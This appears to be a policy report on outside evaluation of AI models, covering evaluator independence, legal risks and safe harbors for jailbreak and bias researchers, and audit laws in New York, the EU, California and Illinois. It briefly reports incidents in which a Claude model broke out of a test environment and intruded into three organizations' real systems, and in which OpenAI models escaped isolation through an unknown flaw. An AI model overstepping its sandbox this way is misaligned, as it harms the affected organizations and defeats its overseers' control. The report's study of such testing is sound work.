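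Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Embedding evaluators at the developer helps, because the most sensitive material can stay on the developer's own machines.

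The tests can be dangerous. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its records of cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and then broke into the real systems of three organizations. A developer could reasonably insist that outside testers cut such environments off from the internet, record everything the model does, and stop the test if it gets out. Isolation can still fail, as it did when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. But the need for conditions on how evaluators run a test doesn't justify control over what they publish afterwards.

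Trade secrets are the hardest reason to assess, because the evidence about a model's risk is often also commercially valuable. A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge how good the evaluators are. Cotra also sees an advantage in competitors reading it, since public documents are the main way companies learn about each other's safety methods.

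Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. Whether that justifies withholding something depends on the kind of information. If competitors copy a better way to monitor agents, everyone is safer, but if they copy a way to train models twice as quickly, outsiders have less time to examine the results. A company that cared mainly about safety would therefore publish nearly everything about its monitoring and redact mostly what speeds up research. Evaluators could report how much of each kind a company had removed, which would help readers judge its motives.

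### Possible remedies

Pooled funding would help evaluators like Accenture most. If all the developers paid into one fund and an independent board hired the evaluators, no single developer could threaten an evaluator's income. Contributions would probably have to be compulsory, because a company could otherwise stop paying after a bad report. Governments could fund evaluators instead, but those evaluators may hesitate to criticize a model the government uses. Neither kind of funding would have let METR publish more of its evidence, since METR already took no fee. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Anthropic's experience will be useful, though the company has an obvious interest in how much power its own examiners get.

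A third party could also assign the evaluators. Reuters reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Random assignment worked in Gujarat, but AI evaluators are too specialized for a simple lottery. An outside body could instead pick a suitable team for each question, and the developer could object to individuals only on stated grounds. OpenAI already screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds, as long as the company doesn't use confidentiality to keep out its critics.

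A duty to disclose redactions would be the easiest reform, because METR, Apollo and Transluce have already negotiated the right to disclose them. A legal duty would extend the practice to evaluators with less bargaining power and prevent companies from negotiating to remove it. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a common standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator did so, readers could compare the terms behind different reports without searching through blog posts. But disclosure only lets readers know that evidence is missing. If a company has removed most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did, readers still can't check the conclusion.

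In those cases, somebody outside the company needs to read the full report. Transluce's plan to give OpenAI's board committee an unredacted copy is a start, and a regulator could receive one on the same day. The July FRONTIER Act would require its licensed verifiers to do roughly this. A regulator could also rule on disputed redactions, where evaluators currently can't overrule a company. The main objections are that officials leak, and that an administration could use a company's secrets as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Companies may fear the second more after this summer's export controls.

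Giving the relevant committees of Congress a copy of the report would make that kind of misuse harder to hide, since members of both parties would have the same document. But more people could then leak it. Congress could limit that risk by letting members and a few technical staff read the report in a secure room, as they do with classified material.

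## Legal risks and protections for researchers who test without permission

A researcher who opens an ordinary account accepts the same terms as every other customer, while an evaluator under contract negotiates what it may test and publish. The ordinary terms often forbid the researcher's test. If the researcher runs it anyway, the company can close the account or sue, and in an extreme case prosecutors could bring charges. American law protects people who look for security flaws better than people who look for other faults, so a researcher who tests a chatbot for racism can have less protection than one who tries to break into it.

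### Breaking the terms of service

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, and its terms of service make that list part of a contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many ordinary research methods, including jailbreaks. Researchers can hardly avoid breaking such terms, because testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech requires asking it to.

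A company would have to show a loss to recover much money for breach of contract, and a researcher who pays for an account and types a few hundred prompts causes almost none. Longpre and colleagues give no example of an AI developer suing a researcher, but fear of a lawsuit can be enough to stop research. They cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X because Elon Musk might sue them. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

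Some researchers avoid needing an account with an AI company by downloading an open model, such as Meta's Llama 2, and testing it on their own computers. This is safer, but it doesn't show how closed models behave, and researchers particularly want to test the products that millions of people use.

### Losing an account

Account suspension is the penalty that researchers have actually faced. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reasons for the suspensions.

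The paper describes one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its co-authors. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus were investigating what they called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned Southen twice after the first results came out. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against anyone who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights.

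Southen did finish the project, but another team had to drop part of its study, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The team was testing Masterkey, a method for jailbreaking chatbots, and left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of the main experiment, partly because repeated attempts got the team's account suspended. It reported no trouble testing the models behind ChatGPT, Bing and Google's Bard. Longpre and colleagues also say OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly. Suspensions seem to have been occasional and hard to predict, which may be enough to discourage a researcher who needs the same account for other work.

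It is harder to tell how much research the risks prevented. The evidence comes from informal discussions among Longpre, co-authors and their colleagues. They described choosing tamer subjects, such as text instead of offensive images, and showing sensitive findings only to a few close contacts. Longpre and co-authors admit that this sample leaves out anyone the risks had deterred completely.

Researchers whose accounts were suspended often had no way to appeal. The comparison covered seven companies, including Google, Meta and Cohere, but found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement actions.

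### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorization or to exceed their authorized access. Federal prosecutors can bring charges under it, and the computer's owner can sue. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorized access, sending a prompt that the terms forbid could be a crime.

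The Supreme Court made that reading much harder to defend in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used a valid login to look up a license plate for money, which broke department rules. The court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded authorized access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse the parts that are open. The majority compared this to a gate that is either up or down, but in a footnote it declined to decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

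A researcher who types a jailbreak into an ordinary account and reads the reply has probably stayed within the access that the account allows. The legal risk is greater if the prompt makes the chatbot reveal another customer's messages, because the researcher never had permission to see them. Opening a new account after a ban is also risky, since the company has told that person not to use the service.

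In May 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must be testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The policy also says that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself for a federal charge, which helps researchers whose work is not about security. Because the policy is not a law, a later administration could withdraw it.

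The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. A civil claim under the act normally requires a loss of at least $5,000, which a few prompts are unlikely to cause. Still, companies sometimes describe prompting as hacking. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in a motion to dismiss that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. U.S. Copyright Office officials later called these allegations vague.

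### What the Copyright Office decided in 2024

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software can also be copyrighted, so researchers worried that getting around a chatbot's safeguards might break the law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One of these already covers good-faith security research.

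Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, and others asked the office to widen the exemption to all research on harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that the exemption would cover disc players with AI in them.

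The office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian agreed. The reason was mostly good news for researchers, because the office concluded that the methods they had described probably didn't violate section 1201 in the first place. It considered three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** A login system does control access, so hacking one could break the law. But researchers were using valid logins, sometimes on new accounts that they had opened after a ban. Most district courts have held that using a valid login is not circumvention, even without permission.
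- **Rate limits.** These stop a user from sending too many requests too quickly. A researcher who slows down to stay under the limit is complying with it, and OpenAI even publishes instructions for doing so.
- **Safeguards in the model and its filters.** These don't work like a lock, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through without any key. In one study, OpenAI's filters failed on 60 percent of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt.

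The office thought that the research was probably lawful under copyright law in other respects too. But the petitioners had to show that section 1201 was hindering their research, and their own evidence suggested that the obstacle was companies closing accounts. Officials countered the petitioners by quoting Longpre and colleagues, who wrote that legal protection would not prevent suspensions. They also worried that an exemption would imply that similar research without one was illegal.

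This reasoning seems sound on the evidence the office had, but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, supported an exemption (Federal Register, 2024). It agreed with the office that section 1201 did not apply to most of the research, but it thought certain prompts might violate it and believed the academics who said the law was discouraging them.

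The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that if a company threatens a researcher under section 1201, the researcher can now cite the office's analysis. (One of its two authors, Harley Geiger, had argued for the exemption at the office's hearing.) But a court could still disagree with the office, and an exemption would have been much safer to rely on. The law probably still forbids breaking encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security.

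Suzanne Wilson, the office's general counsel, said the decision was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Librarian urged Congress to consider the subject because a process about copyright protection was "ill-suited" to it. After the decision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the Justice Department was exploring protections under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for people who disclose AI flaws.

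The U.S. Copyright Office stopped accepting petitions for the next round of exemptions in August 2026 and has sorted those for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December and opponents by 22 February. Researchers will probably have to wait until October 2027 for any new exemption to take effect.

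### A legal and a technical safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies solve most of this problem themselves by making two promises. More than 100 people initially signed an open letter, released with the paper in March 2024, asking AI companies to make these promises.

Under the legal safe harbor, the company would promise not to sue researchers for good-faith research. It would state that it regards such research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that it will not bring claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the research, but only for that purpose. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

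The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, and would not restrict a study because it went against the company's interests. It would offer an access program with independent review of proposals, a transparent appeals process, and reinstatement for anyone it had wrongly suspended.

In return, researchers would have to follow rules that security researchers already know:

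- They test only the systems that the company has listed.
- They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would be illegal.
- They don't disrupt the service, destroy data or harm other users.
- They don't deliberately look at other people's data. If a flaw exposes some, they stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

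Both promises would cover any output that the usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and misinformation. The most important condition is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. Such a promise does little to protect researchers when their findings embarrass the company, which is when they need protection.

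### What companies have adopted

Before the paper was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear what these terms covered. In August 2024 Anthropic announced payments for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics, at first by invitation only. The program rewards researchers Anthropic has picked but doesn't protect others.

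The Stanford HAI review of February 2025 showed that progress after that was slow. In the same month, IBM (2025) published a safe harbor policy that covers only tests for "a security flaw or vulnerability". *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) had noted the same gap in federal policy, where Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing similar for AI safety research.

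The company HackerOne runs bug bounties, programs in which organizations pay outsiders who report flaws. In January 2026 it tried to fill the gap with a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which organizations can adopt to authorize tests of their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). The text builds on a statement for ordinary security research that HackerOne introduced in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop reports that the new text also covers AI safety and unintended behavior.

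With a shared text, researchers don't have to interpret a different policy for every company. But HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page presents the AI statement and the security statement as separate documents, so an organization could presumably adopt the security statement without the AI one. HackerOne is also paid by companies that want testing, and the companies that most need outside scrutiny may not be among its customers.

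### Testing one chatbot for a security hole and for racial bias

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives advice on loans. Ana wants to know whether a clever prompt can make it reveal other customers' messages. Ben wants to know whether it treats Black applicants worse, so he sends it 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then tries to talk it into rejecting people because of their race. Both want to help the bank's customers, and neither has asked for permission. The bank's safe harbor, like IBM's, covers only security flaws.

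| Step | Ana (security hole) | Ben (racial bias) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the bank's policy | The safe harbor authorizes the test | The safe harbor doesn't apply, and the terms forbid producing discriminatory content |
| Sending the prompts | Seeing a stranger's messages could break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the bank has authorized the test and the Justice Department's policy covers it | Reading replies to one's own prompts probably isn't a crime, but the Justice Department's protection for security research doesn't apply |
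| Breaking the encryption on the bank's phone app to study the software | The security exemption to section 1201 covers tests on Ana's own phone | No exemption applies |
| Appealing after the bank suspends the account | Ana can point to the bank's own authorization | Ben has broken the terms and can only ask for leniency |
| Reporting the result | The security team has a process for it and may pay a reward | Ben may have to write to customer service |

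Ana's testing is riskier, yet she has more protection at every step, partly because security researchers spent years winning these rules before chatbots existed. This difference is hard to justify now. A leak of private messages is serious, but a chatbot that steers Black customers away from loans could harm thousands of people without any of them noticing.

If the bank adopted the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues propose, Ben would be nearly as well off as Ana in the first, fourth and fifth rows. The bank's promise would also help with the second row, because access the owner has authorized is much harder to call hacking. But the bank can't extend the Justice Department's policy or grant an exemption to section 1201. It could authorize Ben to open up its own software, but not any part of the app that belongs to another company.

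Ben might try to describe the bias as a security flaw. Some cases are both, such as a hidden instruction that makes the chatbot discriminate. But a researcher who stretches the definition relies on the bank, and possibly a prosecutor, to accept that description afterwards.

### Reporting a flaw

Protection from lawsuits doesn't help much if nobody at the company reads the report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre and a larger group that included security experts and lawyers, argued that flaw reporting was far less developed in AI than in software security. It recommended that researchers use a standard form, so that companies can reproduce and rank the flaws reported to them. It also called for companies to run disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaws and include a legal safe harbor, and for a system that passes each report to everyone it affects.

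The last recommendation matters because one flaw can affect many AI systems. Researchers have tested the same jailbreaks on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, and a bank or hospital that builds a product on one of these models may inherit its weaknesses. In the example, Ben might not know whether the bias comes from the bank's instructions or from the model the bank bought. Without a shared system, he would have to report it to both the bank and the model's developer under two sets of rules, and the developer's other customers would still be unaware of it.

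*Safe harbor and the future of AI flaw reporting*, Ellis's post for the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, supports a similar plan. It draws on the history of software security and calls for standard protections, better reporting infrastructure and coordinated disclosure.

The disclosure practices used in software security work well for some AI flaws. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reveal personal information from its training data. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, as they would have done with a software bug. These practices suit bias less well. Attackers gain little from knowing that a chatbot is biased, so there is less reason for secrecy. Customers also have a stronger interest in knowing, because the company may need to retrain the model to reduce the bias, which can take longer than 90 days. Researchers who find bias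 should therefore probably not have to wait as long to publish as those who find security flaws.

Companies also need to be able to warn each other. A 2015 federal law gave broad liability protection to organizations that share information for cybersecurity purposes, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that protections for sharing information about other kinds of AI flaws are much less clear.

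### Whether a safe harbor would shelter malicious users

Legal protection for testing without permission can't depend on a person's job title, because someone who wants a model's help with a crime could claim to be a researcher, and some dangerous users may really be researchers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

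Longpre and colleagues would instead judge people afterwards by what they did. A user who extracted instructions for a weapon and told nobody would lose the protection for breaking the disclosure rules. Anyone who broke the law or harmed other users would also lose it. Researchers would have to be able to justify their work in court, and the company could investigate as it does now. Brundage and colleagues also reject blanket immunity and would make protection depend on responsible disclosure.

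A company that offers researchers a legal safe harbor gives up its threat to sue them, but it loses little protection against misuse. The threat of a lawsuit has little effect on criminals, who tend to hide their identity and already risk prison. It has much more effect on academics, who publish under their own names.

The answer is weaker for the technical safe harbor, because a malicious user does the damage before anyone reviews the account. A dishonest user could also satisfy the disclosure rule by reporting a jailbreak after getting what they wanted from it. Longpre and colleagues offer two ways to separate researchers from criminals.

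The first is independent vetting, in which companies would let universities, nonprofits or a public body decide who gets a research account. Each organization would have its own access keys, so the company could trace misuse to it and hold it responsible. Meta has shared social media data in a similar way, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. For AI, the paper suggests starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that already works with developers and nonprofits. But a company could accept only a few friendly partners and exclude its critics, and independent artists like Southen might have no institution to vouch for them.

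The other option is a proper appeal. The company would keep its automatic suspensions, but a researcher could ask for a review under published criteria, ideally by outsiders. This adds no danger while the account is closed, and the company doesn't have to approve people in advance. But appeals are slow. If the company replaces a model after two months, a study of it may be worthless by the time the researcher wins.

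The paper dates from March 2024, and models have become far more dangerous since, as the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests showed. A company has good reason to immediately suspend the account of a user who seems to be planning a serious cyberattack, even if that user turns out to be a researcher. The sensible approach is probably to vet researchers before they work on weapons or serious cyberattacks, and to rely on appeals for all other research, such as testing whether a chatbot discriminates against loan applicants.

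### What a company's promise can't do

A company can give up its own right to sue a researcher, but it can't stop prosecutors from bringing charges. Its authorization would still be useful evidence that the researcher was not hacking, because liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether access was authorized. Authorization would not help if the output itself is illegal. Someone who deliberately gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children may commit a crime in some jurisdictions, whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to give clear guidance and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors for such tests. Until governments do so, outside researchers can't safely test whether a model will produce these images.

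The Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't bind the states. In 2021 Missouri threatened legal action against a reporter who had found a security flaw in a state website.

The promise also does not bind other companies. If Ana's prompt reached a server that belonged to the bank's cloud provider, the bank could not have authorized that. HackerOne told the Copyright Office that a model's developer might welcome research on bias while the businesses that run copies of the model do not. A researcher who tests a product built by three companies may need a promise from each, and may not know who they are.

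Finally, a company can rewrite its policy to remove protections for researchers. A researcher who relied on the old version would have a good argument in court but would still have to pay a lawyer, and later studies would have no protection. Companies could make the promise firmer by putting it in a contract, which Brundage and colleagues say does not require waiting for legislation.

Only a statute could protect researchers from every company at once and also bind prosecutors. The immunity in the July FRONTIER Act would not have covered unlicensed researchers like Ana and Ben. Congress could cover them by extending the existing protections for security research to research on other harmful AI behavior, and researchers would have the same duties to avoid harm and report flaws. They would still need a fair way to appeal account closures, because Congress could not easily make companies keep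 a particular customer's account open.

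## Audit duties already in law and how far they are met

A law can require outside checks of a company, but the checks may not happen or may be worth little. The best evidence comes from New York City, where employers have had to commission yearly audits of their hiring software since July 2023. Researchers looked for these audits at 391 employers and found 18. The laws on frontier AI are too new for a similar count, and most require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

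| | Status in December 2026 | Duty to disclose outside evaluation | Duty to undergo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Yes, a summary of each audit | Yes, a yearly bias audit |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, for companies that sign it | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | Yes, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes | No |
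| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, a yearly audit from 2028 |
| California AB 1 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Would build on SB 53 | Would put evaluators inside companies |

### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give applicants in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

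The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most selected group. The result is called the impact ratio. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is:

0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, at least until someone sues under another law. The auditor also doesn't have to check for bias by age or disability, or test whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

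The city's rules narrow the law further. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's opinion. An employer who gives the tool's score and the interview equal weight is exempt. Each employer decides for itself whether it is exempt, and outsiders can't see how its recruiters weigh the score.

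### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers as a job applicant would and recorded whether each had posted an audit report and a notice about its software. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Of the 391 employers, 18 (4.6 percent) had posted an audit and 3.3 percent had posted a notice. Neither figure is a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 the law covered. The compliance rate for audits would be 4.6 percent if the law covered all of them, but 90 percent if it covered only 20, including the 18 that posted one. An employer without an audit on its website might use no software, use it in a way that is exempt, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

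The students may also have missed some reports that were hard to find. That would make the count too low, but applicants would presumably have missed them too.

Nearly all the audits the students did find had impact ratios above 0.8, but employers had good reason to publish only favorable results. An employer that got a bad ratio could stop using the tool, or give its score slightly less weight and decide that the law no longer applied. The published audits therefore can't show whether hiring software in New York is generally fair.

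*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who work under the law, suggests that the audits had other problems. Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law was vague on such matters, so auditors, software vendors and employers settled them in practice. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but they do show that a published audit report may not be thorough.

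### What the state comptroller found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found the department's enforcement ineffective. The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in the period examined. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of their calls about such software went to the wrong place.

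The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They could only call them potential, presumably because, like the students, they had difficulty telling a violation from an exemption. But unclear law can't entirely explain the gap between one and 17, and the department evidently didn't check very carefully.

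Relying on complaints was never likely to work here, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know an employer used. They are supposed to learn about it from the notice, but an employer that ignores the law won't post one.

One remedy would be to require every employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement with either an audit or the reason it is exempt. The department could then check the reasons, and an employer that filed nothing would be breaking the law. Employers who are rightly exempt would have extra paperwork, but only a few lines.

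### When the EU's Code requires outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets developers do the evaluations themselves. The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, is stricter but voluntary. Developers can sign it to show that they are meeting their duties under the act. According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

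The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for "systemic risks", such as giving help with biological weapons or escaping human control, in addition to doing their own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access these evaluators should get, including to the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. If granted, this access would be deeper than most evaluators had when Casper and colleagues criticized black-box audits in 2024.

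The developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if the developer has made a reasonable effort to find qualified evaluators and failed. A reasonable effort could be a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

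The first exception makes sense for a minor update, since repeating every test would waste evaluators' limited time. But the developer makes the comparison and has an interest in finding its new model unremarkable. The second exception could apply quite often, because so few organizations can do this work. A developer might also offer terms so restrictive that good evaluators refuse, and then report that none were available.

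A developer that uses either exception has to justify it to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. The AI Office can therefore tell an exempt developer from one that is breaking its promise, which New York City's department often could not do for employers. The public can see less than the AI Office because developers are allowed to publish only summaries of these reports.

According to CSIS, the evaluation clause was controversial even with the exceptions. Companies complained that it went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". A company that dislikes the clause can also refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. Meta still has to follow the act, which has no such clause.

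### What the Code promises researchers

The Code also offers outside evaluators something close to the safe harbors that researchers have proposed in the United States. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

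Signatories also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The company may ask for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

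The time limit is better than the terms OpenAI's evaluators have announced, which let the company request delays. But these promises seem to cover only people the company has accepted as evaluators. The Code probably gives no new protection to a researcher who opens an ordinary account and finds that a chatbot discriminates against Black borrowers. The promises also cover only systemic risks, and bias in loan advice may not count as one.

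Nobody appears to have published how many models outsiders have evaluated because of the Code, or how often developers have used each exception. The AI Office has the information to count both, and it could publish a number for each exception without revealing any secrets.

### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has two clauses about outside evaluation, which apply only to developers above the law's computing and revenue thresholds. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a safety framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used none can comply by disclosing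 that.

SB 53 can indirectly create a duty to undergo evaluation, because it requires a developer to follow its own framework. If the framework promises that outsiders will test every new model, releasing one without such a test would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

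Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that a California Assembly committee added mandatory outside audits to an AI safety bill and approved it by nine votes to none in July 2025. The audits would have started in 2030, but a later analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed them.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. As introduced, it would have required large developers to hire auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers dropped that requirement before the bill became law. The 2026 amendments, as published by the New York State Senate, repeat California's two disclosure clauses almost word for word but allow larger penalties, up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The act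 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so as of December 2026 it has produced no evidence about compliance.

California's first official report is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. These reports will mainly cover safety incidents, and neither state has to count how many models outsiders evaluated. A group of students could make that count for California by reading the developer's report on each new frontier model. This would be easier than studying hiring software because the law covers only a few large developers and requires the disclosure for every new model, so a missing one would be a violation. The count would show how often developers use outside evaluators, though readers could learn little from a line in a report about how much those evaluators saw.

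*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment on SB 53's first year, defends the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and government bodies verifying their claims. The report nevertheless concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and until it does, the state is relying on companies' claims much more than it is checking them.

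### Laws about auditors that don't require an audit

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that companies must now submit to audits.

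California's AB 1405 and SB 53 probably don't require AI developers to undergo audits. In 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed an earlier version of AB 1405, which applied to audits required by other state laws. If the final text kept that definition, the bill's registry governs auditors' conduct only when another law requires an audit, and SB 53 doesn't require one. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the registry has until 1 January 2029 to become fully operational.

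It may still be sensible to register auditors before requiring audits. New York City required audits without first registering auditors, and people there disagreed about who was qualified. Virginia is being even more cautious. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that its legislators considered licensing verification organizations but passed a law to study the idea instead.

### Illinois requires an audit

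Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to undergo an independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, but the audit duty doesn't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers the same large developers as SB 53.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. For security, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

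The auditor checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, not whether its models are safe. A company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and get a clean report. Such an audit might still catch a lapse like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filter, if the framework covered that filter.

In other respects, the scheme resembles the old one for factories in Gujarat, where auditors failed to report most violations. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law forbids making the fee depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year still has a reason to please the developer. The audit rules don't provide for anyone to repeat part of the auditor's work, which was an important part of Gujarat's reform. They also don't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, although Gujarat's old rules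 did.

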